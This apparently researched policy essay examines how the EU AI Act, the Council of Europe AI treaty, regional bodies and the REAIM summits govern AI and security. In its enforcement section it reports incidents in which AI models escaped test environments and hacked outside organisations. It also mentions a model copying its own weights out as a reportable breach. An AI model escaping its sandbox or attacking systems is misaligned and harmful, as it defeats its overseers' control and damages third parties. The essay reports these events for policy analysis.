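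To test the model, the company could then put it in a sealed network with a copy of the hospital software, give it the tools a gang would have, and count how often it breaks in. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) generally requires state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. This guards against a company letting the model try once and reporting that it failed. Companies must also normally bring in independent evaluators.

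The company compares the results with the limits in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If the model breaks in too often, the company has to reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests or by offering its strongest hacking abilities only to vetted customers. It then tests again, repeating the cycle until the risk is acceptable. It must also secure the weights against theft, including by its own employees.

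Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. After release, it must make a first report within two days if the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cyber security breach, and within ten days for a death. Such breaches include the model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

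The company sets the limits itself, a weakness that NATO's principles share. But the AI Office sees the company's framework and report and can challenge a limit that is too generous, a power that NATO's Review Board lacks.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included more than two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list. Article 55 still applies to Meta and DeepSeek if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but the AI Office then has to assess each company's methods individually.

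### Powers, penalties and the digital omnibus

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. It can order a company to reduce a risk, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers. For a company that can raise billions from investors, losing European customers may well be a more serious threat than a fine.

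A month before these powers began, Parliament and the Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI. They said technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, border control and critical infrastructure by 16 months, to December 2027. The new date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, is August 2028. The omnibus also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

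The EU delayed some rules that clearly affect security, but not its powers over frontier models. The amendment was adopted less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. That speed weakens the US case for non-binding texts, at least where no state has a veto. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on the rules, because companies and governments persuaded the EU to postpone many of them before they had applied.

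### The first enforcement cases

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first opportunity to use its powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

By early September the Commission had sent selected developers its first requests for information, covering cyber security, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the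 hacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Among other things, the Office wanted to know whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Formal investigations had not begun by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says they could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

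The companies have a plausible defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. On this reading, the Act does not limit how carelessly a company can test a dangerous model before putting it on the market.

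The Commission can answer by citing Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters had planned trials in mind rather than escapes.

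The Commission's argument looks stronger for tested models that were already on sale than for unreleased ones, because the companies had Article 55 duties for the models on sale. The victims' location may also matter, since Article 55 is about risks "at Union level" and the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

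The Council of Europe began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. All 46 member states negotiated it, together with the EU and the organisation's observers: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay also joined the negotiations. Russia had lost its membership in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and China did not take part.

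States outside Europe can join the treaty because its negotiators wanted what the preamble calls "a globally applicable legal framework". The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime was also open to non-European states, and the United States and Japan joined it. Any state that helped negotiate the AI treaty may sign it (Council of Europe, 2024). Other states need an invitation, which the organisation can issue only after the treaty enters into force and with every party's consent. India and Kenya did not help negotiate the treaty, so they cannot join yet, and a single party could block either of them later.

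The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires governments to ensure, through their own laws, that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a welfare office used AI to refuse someone a benefit, and the decision significantly affected that person's rights, the government would have to make sure the office kept records, the person had enough information to contest the decision, and an authority would hear a complaint. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems throughout their life and consider whether to ban particular uses.

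Parties to the treaty have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. Each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act.

Each party to the treaty must have an independent national body to oversee compliance and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations but cannot impose fines, and parties settle disputes by negotiation. A party can leave after giving a little over three months' notice. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that when the first states signed, commentators complained that the treaty had loopholes and lacked enforcement mechanisms.

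For now the treaty has a more basic problem. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, and it has one. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories in October 2026:

| Signatories | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 15 May 2026 |
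| Council of Europe members outside the EU: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | None |
| States outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | None |

The EU's ratification does less to bring the treaty into force than one might expect, because EU members such as France and Germany cannot ratify alongside it. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the member governments concluded that the subject falls under the EU's exclusive powers, so only the EU itself should become a party. The three required ratifications from Council of Europe member states must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. Even if four more signatories, three of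 them from that group, had ratified on 10 December 2026, the treaty would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027.

The EU also wants 27 votes in the conference of the parties, one for each of its member states. If the treaty started with five parties, the EU would have 27 votes and the other four parties would have four in total. The other parties can refuse, since the parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus. The EU's fallback is to let its member states join individually after all.

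### What the exemptions take out

Both the AI Act and the treaty exempt national security. The Act's exemption, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, depends heavily on the word "exclusively".

| | AI Act | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" |
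| National security | The same clause, and member states keep all their powers in this field | A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to protecting its national security interests |
| Condition attached | None in the clause itself | National security activities must respect international law, including human rights law |
| Research before release | Exempt, except testing in real-world conditions | Exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

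The treaty's defence exclusion is broader, because it covers any matter related to national defence. Its national security clause is softer, because a government may choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. A government that chooses not to must still respect human rights law, which already binds it.

These clauses arguably remove the security content. The Act does not cover a command system like NATO's Maven as long as armies use it only for military purposes, nor does it cover an intelligence agency's surveillance software. *Recital 24*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion of military AI partly by noting that public international law governs it, but the CCW talks have yet to settle what that law requires of autonomous weapons. National security is also outside the treaty's obligations, and the EU has told the Commission to "refrain from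 discussing or taking any position" on it at meetings of the treaty's parties.

The EU's AI Act matters for security because it covers civilian frontier models, which are themselves a security matter. A company that sells one model to both the public and an army must still test it for biological and cyber risks and protect its weights, because the model is not exclusively military. The army's use of the model is exempt. All four of the default risks in the Code of Practice could appear in a defence ministry's threat assessment, and the Commission's first enforcement cases are about hacking. A model built only for a defence ministry would probably escape these duties.

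The reply largely holds for the AI Act, because the exemption removes the rules on how governments use AI for security but keeps those on what companies must do about dangerous models. It is much weaker for the Council of Europe's treaty, which mainly binds governments and has no specific duties on biological weapons, cyber attacks or the theft of model weights. Once its parties set aside defence and national security, the treaty is chiefly about human rights, as the negotiators intended.

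Governments could also stretch the exemptions. The Act covers police work, which counts as public security, but not intelligence services' work on national security, even though both can use the same face recognition software on the same crowd. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, the difficulty of separating national from public security creates legal uncertainty, and a future ruling might bring the Act's scope into line with earlier case law. In cases about communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

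For frontier models, the research exemption may matter more than the military one. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved no army or intelligence service, and the companies' best defence is that they were still testing. The Council of Europe's treaty is stricter here, at least on paper, because its research exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights. A test in which an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and reads people's private data would plausibly fall outside the exemption.

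## How regional organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America form common positions

On AI and security, regional organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America mostly produce common positions. These are agreed texts on how members think governments should handle a technology, or on what they want from negotiations elsewhere. The organisations lack the EU's power to fine AI companies, and they do not run command networks like NATO's.

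Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) differ greatly in which commitments they could carry out at home, so a text that needs the agreement of all of them cannot require much. Singapore published a national AI strategy in 2019 and has its own AI safety institute. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025, is one of the poorest countries in Asia.

Suppose an official proposes that members "must test every AI-enabled weapon before buying it". A government with no testing laboratory asks to add "where capacity allows". Another does not want its neighbours examining its purchases, so it adds "in line with national law" and changes "must test" to "should consider testing". The final sentence obliges nobody to test, but the members' diplomats can tell a UN meeting that the whole region regards testing as good practice, and a small state can cite the sentence when a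 supplier refuses to share its test results.

Speaking as a group helps states with small delegations most. At the March 2026 session of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, 49 countries spoke for themselves or for a group, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally compiled by treaty campaigners. Its list of the 25 most active speakers includes no African countries, one ASEAN member (Singapore) and five countries from Latin America and the Caribbean. But one statement by the African Group, which speaks for the CCW's African parties, put all of them on record as wanting a binding treaty.

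### ASEAN and the rule of non-interference

ASEAN's 11 members decide by consultation and consensus. Their 2007 charter also commits them not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. If they cannot agree, their leaders may choose another way to settle the matter, but the charter does not provide for a majority vote.

In February 2024 ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which is voluntary and is for organisations that develop or use AI for commercial and other non-military purposes. Its seven principles, which include security and safety, are about as general as NATO's. Its advice on human supervision is more practical. A company considers how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then decides whether a person must approve each decision, watch and step in when needed, or leave the system to run. For example, a shop could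 let software recommend shoes without supervision, while a hospital would want a doctor to approve a diagnosis.

ASEAN ministers added a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. It covers risks such as false answers, deepfakes and leaks of confidential data, and recommends testing, incident reporting and marking the origin of AI-generated content. ASEAN does not require companies to follow it. European officials had lobbied Asian governments to pass binding laws like the EU's, but ASEAN left that choice to each member. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025.

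Within ASEAN, defence ministers are responsible for military AI. At a meeting in Penang, Malaysia, in February 2025, they issued a joint statement on cooperation on AI in the defence sector. The statement concerns what the members' armed forces might do together. It does not restrict any weapon or call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

ASEAN's principle of non-interference helps to explain such wording. Myanmar's armed forces have been fighting a civil war since they seized power in 2021, and both sides use drones. If ASEAN listed unlawful military uses of AI, readers could take the list as a judgement on Myanmar, which is a member. Members would find it even harder to agree on an inspection system, because officials from one country would have to examine another's weapons. They can more easily agree on wording about exchanging experience and building skills, because it doesn't accuse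 any member of wrongdoing.

ASEAN members also have different interests in autonomous weapons. The Philippines hosted a conference on them for the wider region in December 2023, whereas Singapore argued in the Geneva talks for a narrow definition of the weapons. Members would have to settle such differences before ASEAN could take a detailed position.

On the other hand, ASEAN's caution lets it bring rivals together. Its defence ministers meet regularly with those of eight outside powers, including China, Russia and the United States. NATO and AUKUS have no comparable forum. The outside powers would probably accept mild language from ASEAN more readily than language from a rival, so these meetings could be a natural place to discuss, for example, warning signals for autonomous vehicles at sea.

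As ASEAN chair in 2025, Malaysia promoted a regional AI safety network in which members would share research and testing methods. ASEAN leaders backed the plan that October. Members without a safety institute could gain more from shared testing methods than from another list of principles.

The Philippines took over as ASEAN chair for 2026. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of its House of Representatives, had said the country would use its year as chair to propose a common legal framework for AI. Any such framework needs the consent of governments that preferred the voluntary guide. ASEAN members have found it easier to negotiate binding rules on trade, and by October 2025 they had largely concluded a digital economy agreement, which they planned to sign in 2026.

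The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include China, Russia, Taiwan and the United States, deals only with economic matters. The AI initiative its leaders adopted in November 2025 covers growth, skills and infrastructure but not military uses.

### The African Union's unfinished position

Ministers of the African Union (AU), which has 55 members, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It is mainly a plan for development. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* sums up the strategy's aims as using AI for development, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. In it, the Council also asked governments to implement the strategy faster, partly by writing national strategies that fit the AU's development goals.

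The African Union's Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 elected states, handles security. Its formal powers are much stronger than ASEAN's. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails, and AU members have promised to accept and carry out its decisions. It has made little use of these powers on AI. *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, from the Council's first meeting devoted to AI, "encourages", "urges" and "appeals to" member states. The Council gave instructions only to the AU's own officials and experts, and most of that work was still unfinished almost two years later.

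| What the Council ordered in June 2024 | What it said in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common African position on AI's impact on peace, security, democracy and development, with the UN summit of September 2024 in view | Officials should "expedite the finalization" |
| A study of the same subject, "as soon as possible" | The same request |
| A common African position on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict | No mention |
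| An AI advisory group, with a report to the Council every six months | The group is at work on a policy brief, and reports should be "periodic" |
| Options for governing AI across the continent, including its military uses | Governments should develop "frameworks/charter" progressively |

In January 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a common African position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Member states may find it easier to agree on how to interpret existing law than on a policy for AI, which some of them are building and others can barely afford.

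A charter would be harder to bring into force than a common position. The Council asked for an African charter on AI at a ministerial meeting in March 2025, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an analysis by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa. In AU practice, a charter is usually a treaty that states have to ratify. The AU's convention on cyber security and personal data, adopted in 2014, took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed. A common position can take effect as soon as the AU adopts it, which is one reason to start with one.

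African priorities also differ from those of NATO or the EU. In 2026 the Council stressed Africa's "AI sovereignty" and called for policies that support keeping data on the continent, transferring technology and disclosing source code. NATO and the EU focus mainly on using AI safely and protecting it from theft, while the AU's governments want to stop depending on foreign companies for it. African governments can therefore see a rule that makes companies restrict access to their most capable models as exclusion, even if NATO and the EU see it as protection. Some African and Asian governments have also joined the China-led WAICO.

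In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) welcomed the April 2026 meeting as the start of a more sober approach, after a first meeting that focused on AI's promise. Both work for Amani Africa, a research organisation that follows the Council closely. They also urged the Council to give more attention to autonomous weapons and AI-driven drone warfare, and warned that different parts of the AU were running separate AI initiatives that could become inconsistent. The communiqués support the first criticism, since neither names autonomous weapons, although the later one endorses "meaningful human control" and both insist on compliance with humanitarian law.

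African diplomats in Geneva have gone further than the Council in Addis Ababa. According to Automated Decision Research, the African Group told the CCW's expert group in September 2026 that its text was "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". African states therefore had a shared negotiating line on one kind of weapon before the AU had a general position on military AI. They could agree more easily on a single yes-or-no question. ISS Africa's *PSC Report 185* describes a similar pattern across African diplomacy, with uneven common positions and the strongest unity on symbolic and governance matters.

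### Conferences in Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

Much of the shared language on autonomous weapons came from regional conferences. Costa Rica held the first in Belén in February 2023, with help from a local foundation, FUNPADEM. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states supported the conference's Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. A month later, the leaders of Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra addressed the subject in a special communiqué at their Ibero-American summit.

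The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons in September 2023 at a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago. Several of its members do not belong to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so they have no part in decisions made under that treaty. The declaration let them take a position on the weapons without first joining it.

Sierra Leone hosted a West African conference on autonomous weapons in Freetown in April 2024. According to allAfrica, representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) used the Freetown Communiqué to support negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions, and to call for urgent talks on meaningful human control. ECOWAS could not start those negotiations itself because it has no authority over the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

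Under all three texts, states would ban some autonomous weapons outright, such as those whose effects nobody can predict, and regulate the rest. A government that wants to keep its air defences can accept this approach because it does not ban every machine that fires by itself. The approach also let dozens of delegations make the same request. On the last night of the November 2026 conference, states dropped its key phrase, "prohibitions and restrictions", along with other wording.

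*Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), a statement by Stop Killer Robots to a UN meeting, says the conferences were "essential in building momentum" and brought in states from outside the usual arms control meetings. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to praise the conferences that called for one.

The timing supports part of its claim. Brazil and Chile had already joined Austria in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument in 2018, so Latin American governments did not need Belén to persuade them. The claim is stronger for the Caribbean and West Africa, where many governments had said little on the subject before. Sierra Leone, for instance, hosted the Freetown conference and later co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2026 draft resolution on autonomous weapons with Egypt and Nigeria. The conference may not have changed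 its policy, since a government that offers to host such a meeting is probably already sympathetic. But preparing a conference gives officials a reason to work out a national position, and some foreign ministries would otherwise have had no position.

### Ninety-eight states

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate for a binding treaty. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported its position. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, puts the number at around 100.

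Other counts from the same autumn range from 76 to 163, mainly because they measure different things.

| States | What they had done |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted in October 2026 for a General Assembly draft calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which might not be binding |
| 130 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since campaigners began monitoring |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, by the middle of the November conference |
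| 76 | Said by September that they were ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the experts' text |

The 130 are the broadest group that wants binding law, but the figure includes statements that a government could make without committing itself to anything. The 76 had made the most specific commitment, because they accepted a particular text as the starting point. Automated Decision Research acknowledges that some of them had not said the result should be binding. The figure of 98 is probably the best guide to the support treaty advocates had in the room, though it includes governments that were only willing to talk as well as firm supporters.

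The growth to 76 supporters shows how a regional group can add states to a common position. At the end of 2025, 46 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the text. Another 26 said so during the March 2026 session, when the African Group made its statement, and four more joined a Brazilian-led statement in September. Some of the 26 spoke for themselves, but so many small delegations would have been unlikely to give separate speeches within a week.

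Among the 26 countries that spoke most often in March, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Support was higher among UN members as a whole, at about two-thirds (130 of 193). Judging opinion by the speeches would therefore underestimate support for a treaty. Group statements partly correct for this by including states that speak less often.

Group statements can also exaggerate support, because they count every member, including any whose government disagrees or has never considered the matter. Burundi voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025 and abstained on the next draft in October 2026, as did the Republic of Congo, while most African states voted in favour. allAfrica treats Burundi's move as progress but concludes that the African position may be less widely shared than its supporters hoped.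 Support in Latin America was also incomplete, since Argentina and Nicaragua abstained in 2025.

The seven states that led the November push and proposed a binding protocol included three from Latin America (Brazil, Mexico and Panama) and three from Europe. A month earlier, Løvold (2026) had predicted in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the result would depend on whether the majority stayed together. On the final night, four of the seven reportedly softened their demands.

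A common position is not much help at that stage, because it usually covers what delegates should ask for but not which compromises they can accept. The states behind the Belén Communiqué agreed in advance to demand a treaty, but they could hardly reconvene in the middle of the night to decide whether "elaborate" was an acceptable substitute for "negotiate". Each delegation had to decide for itself or call its capital.

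A majority of parties could still start negotiations through another procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree (at least 65 of the 128), he must convene a conference to negotiate it. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, five more than required.

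Those 70 had not agreed to use Article 8, however. Many want the United States and Russia to take part, and some may have offered to negotiate only because they expected the consensus rule to protect them. A conference called under Article 8 might also adopt the CCW's habit of deciding by consensus, which would restore the veto. But at least no single state could block the talks from opening, and Stop Killer Robots notes that states outside the convention could attend, including those Caribbean ones.

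### What governments told UNIDIR

The best evidence of governments' views on military uses of AI outside the treaty campaigns comes from two rounds of regional consultations held before the REAIM summits of 2024 and 2026. The summits' hosts convened the consultations, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote up the results. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher, attended all ten consultations.

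| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with the Pacific in 2025) | Singapore, 27 February | Seoul, 20–21 May |
| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Istanbul, 23 May | Islamabad, 17–18 June |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June |
| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Nairobi, 27–28 August |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | New York and online, 8–9 December |

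The Istanbul meeting also covered south-east Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. Officials represented their governments, alongside experts from bodies such as the UN's disarmament office, the Organization of Turkic States, Kenya's National Defence University and FUNPADEM. In 2025 the organisers also sought the views of companies, academics and civil society.

Governments in all or most regions agreed on six points in 2024, according to Afina, in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*:

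- AI offers real benefits to armed forces if they use it responsibly
- its use must comply with international law and respect ethical concerns
- people must remain part of the process so that someone is accountable
- companies, researchers and civil society should have a part in the discussion
- regions need their own dialogue, because local conditions differ
- states with less expertise need help to build it

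These points are broad enough for almost any government to accept, including those that oppose a treaty. A state could endorse all six and still buy a weapon that selects human targets on its own. Afina warns that regions approached each of the six differently.

The differences are a better guide to what a global rule would have to overcome. Afina grouped them under local circumstances, legal traditions, the ranking of risks, resources, and what governments want the effort to achieve. Latin American and Caribbean governments, for example, widened their consultations in both years beyond military AI to include policing, border security and organised crime. In a country that fears drug gangs more than invasion, a rule limited to armies would not cover the AI that security forces are most likely to use. A European defence ministry, however, might not want a military text to cover border surveillance.

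Afina argues that such differences need not fragment the rules, provided that governments coordinate and understand one another's reasons. This seems right about priorities, since one region can work on policing while another works on submarines. It is less convincing about the final result, because a government that wants a binding ban and one that wants voluntary guidance may understand each other's reasons and still be unable to sign the same text.

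By 2025 the discussion had become more practical. According to Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, governments reported progress on national AI strategies, rules for their defence ministries, legal reviews of weapons and purchasing. They also worried more about armed groups obtaining AI, escalation between nuclear-armed states and the security of supply chains. Participants in every region now said that companies are decisive in military AI because they design the systems, choose the data and often maintain the product after the sale.

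In each 2025 consultation, participants worked through a fictional scenario. They had to decide what assurances they would demand before buying three AI products: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones and software that advises commanders. They then discussed how to respond when something went wrong. The exercise drew attention to details that declarations often omit, such as the design of the operator's screen and the records a supplier keeps. Officers need to see the reason for a recommendation to exercise meaningful control, and investigators need logs to establish what happened.

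Many governments also said they preferred UN forums to outside initiatives for talks between states. They wanted REAIM to continue, but without duplicating or competing with the UN's work. REAIM's own organisers convened the consultations, and South Korea and Spain paid for the study, so this finding runs against the sponsors' interest and is more credible than the participants' praise for the summits. The preference makes sense for a small state, which has a vote in the General Assembly whoever hosts the next summit.

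### What happens at home

Very little is known about whether any of these texts has changed what governments or armies do. The closest thing to a survey is the 2025 consultations, in which states reported their own progress. A government might count a published strategy as progress even if its armed forces had never read it. The consultations also took place during wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, which gave defence ministries other reasons to write AI policies, so regional dialogue may explain only part of the progress.

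Compliance with the texts is hard to check because they contain few commitments that an outsider could measure. Parties to the Council of Europe's treaty will have to report within two years of joining. ASEAN's guide imposes no such duty on companies or governments, and the African Union's Council asked its own officials, rather than its members, for reports. No one at ECOWAS is responsible for checking whether a West African army's purchase of an autonomous drone is consistent with the Freetown Communiqué.

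UN votes are the easiest way to check whether states keep to their regional positions, because the votes are public. Most African and Latin American states have voted in line with theirs. But UN votes reflect what foreign ministries say, and it is defence ministries that sign weapons contracts. African civilians have reason to care about those contracts, since the UN's human rights office reported that drones killed over 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026. In citing this figure, allAfrica notes that such incidents do not establish that the drones chose their own targets.

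Hassen's analysis suggests a rule that would be easier to verify. African governments buying such systems would require the supplier to disclose the targeting functions and test results, and would reassess the weapon after each software change. She draws the lesson from cluster munitions, which foreign companies made and which have continued to harm African civilians. A government could adopt this rule without waiting for the Geneva talks or an African common position, and a parliament or an auditor could check compliance by reading the contract. A supplier might refuse one small buyer and sell to someone else, but if all 12 members of ECOWAS asked for the same clause, a supplier that refused would lose sales across the region.

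## How summits on military AI collect endorsements

The regional consultations fed into the REAIM summits, which cover all military uses of AI. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a non-binding text and a list of the states that endorse it.

The host government drafts the text and consults other governments on it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) said after the third REAIM summit that it had advised every host. The host presents the text at the end of the meeting, and each government decides whether to endorse it. Governments that need longer can add their names later. In his speech at the close of the first summit, Hoekstra (2023) asked the audience to help persuade more countries to join.

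No state has a veto under this method. Russia could hold up the CCW conference of November 2026 by refusing to agree, but a government that dislikes a sentence in a REAIM text can only decline to endorse the text. Objectors still have some influence, because the host wants many endorsements and so has a reason to soften any sentence that would put many governments off. Governments can also attend without endorsing anything, which keeps them in the discussion but makes the summits look more united than they are.

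### Three texts and their supporters

The first text, the Call to Action by REAIM (2023), was mostly a statement of shared concern. Its supporters admitted that they could not fully foresee how AI would affect military affairs. They recognised that adopting AI late could put an army at a disadvantage, and adopting it before testing it enough could cause accidental harm. They invited states to write national strategies and principles.

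Governments became more specific in Seoul, where the Blueprint for Action by REAIM (2024) named five uses of AI that deserve particular attention: weapons, software that supports combat decisions, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It uses the word "commit" three times, each time about further talks or cooperation.

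The third text, Pathways to Action, came out of a summit in A Coruña, Spain, and is largely about what defence ministries should do at home.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action, 25 points | Blueprint for Action, 20 paragraphs | Pathways to Action, 28 paragraphs |
| States endorsing at the close | About 60 | 61 | 35 |
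| Latest count | 58 | 63 | 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The counts for the first two summits vary slightly. Hoekstra spoke of more than 60 countries in The Hague, but a commission the Dutch government later set up counted 58. The figure of 61 for Seoul comes from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

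The share of attending states that signed fell in 2026 by much more than these discrepancies. In The Hague, roughly three-quarters had signed by the end, based on a Courthouse News report that about 20 had not. In Seoul, about two-thirds signed. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 did, or 41%. Five more had joined by 26 February and another five by July, when the host's list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 states. No later additions are known.

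### Why governments held back

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates in A Coruña, some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements because relations between the United States and its European allies were tense and uncertain. Others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, said Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that momentum faded when the summit was delayed from the second half of 2025 to February 2026.

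Waldersee's report contains no explanation from the American or Chinese government. The United States had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI two months earlier, so it probably objected to more than the wording of one summit text.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each player gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. A government that restricts its own use of AI fears that its adversaries will not restrict theirs.

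The comparison fits a ban better than it fits most of Pathways to Action. An army that tests its targeting software and trains the people who use it gives up little fighting power and may gain some. But testing and training take time, and Brekelmans said that Russia and China were moving very fast. The dilemma is mainly about how long a country can test without falling behind.

The list of 45 includes 31 members of the Council of Europe but only four African states (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three from Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). Five EU members are missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, which would fit the explanation about transatlantic tension. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed.

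A government that does not endorse a summit document may still want stronger commitments. Seven states proposed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama had endorsed Pathways to Action, but Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand had not. Their reasons for not endorsing it do not appear in any of the published accounts.

### What Pathways to Action asks for

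The text's central sentence is an invitation, although news reports described the text as a commitment. The endorsing states "invite all stakeholders", including themselves, to take 21 steps. REAIM groups the steps under law and general practice, national measures, international measures, and work with companies and researchers.

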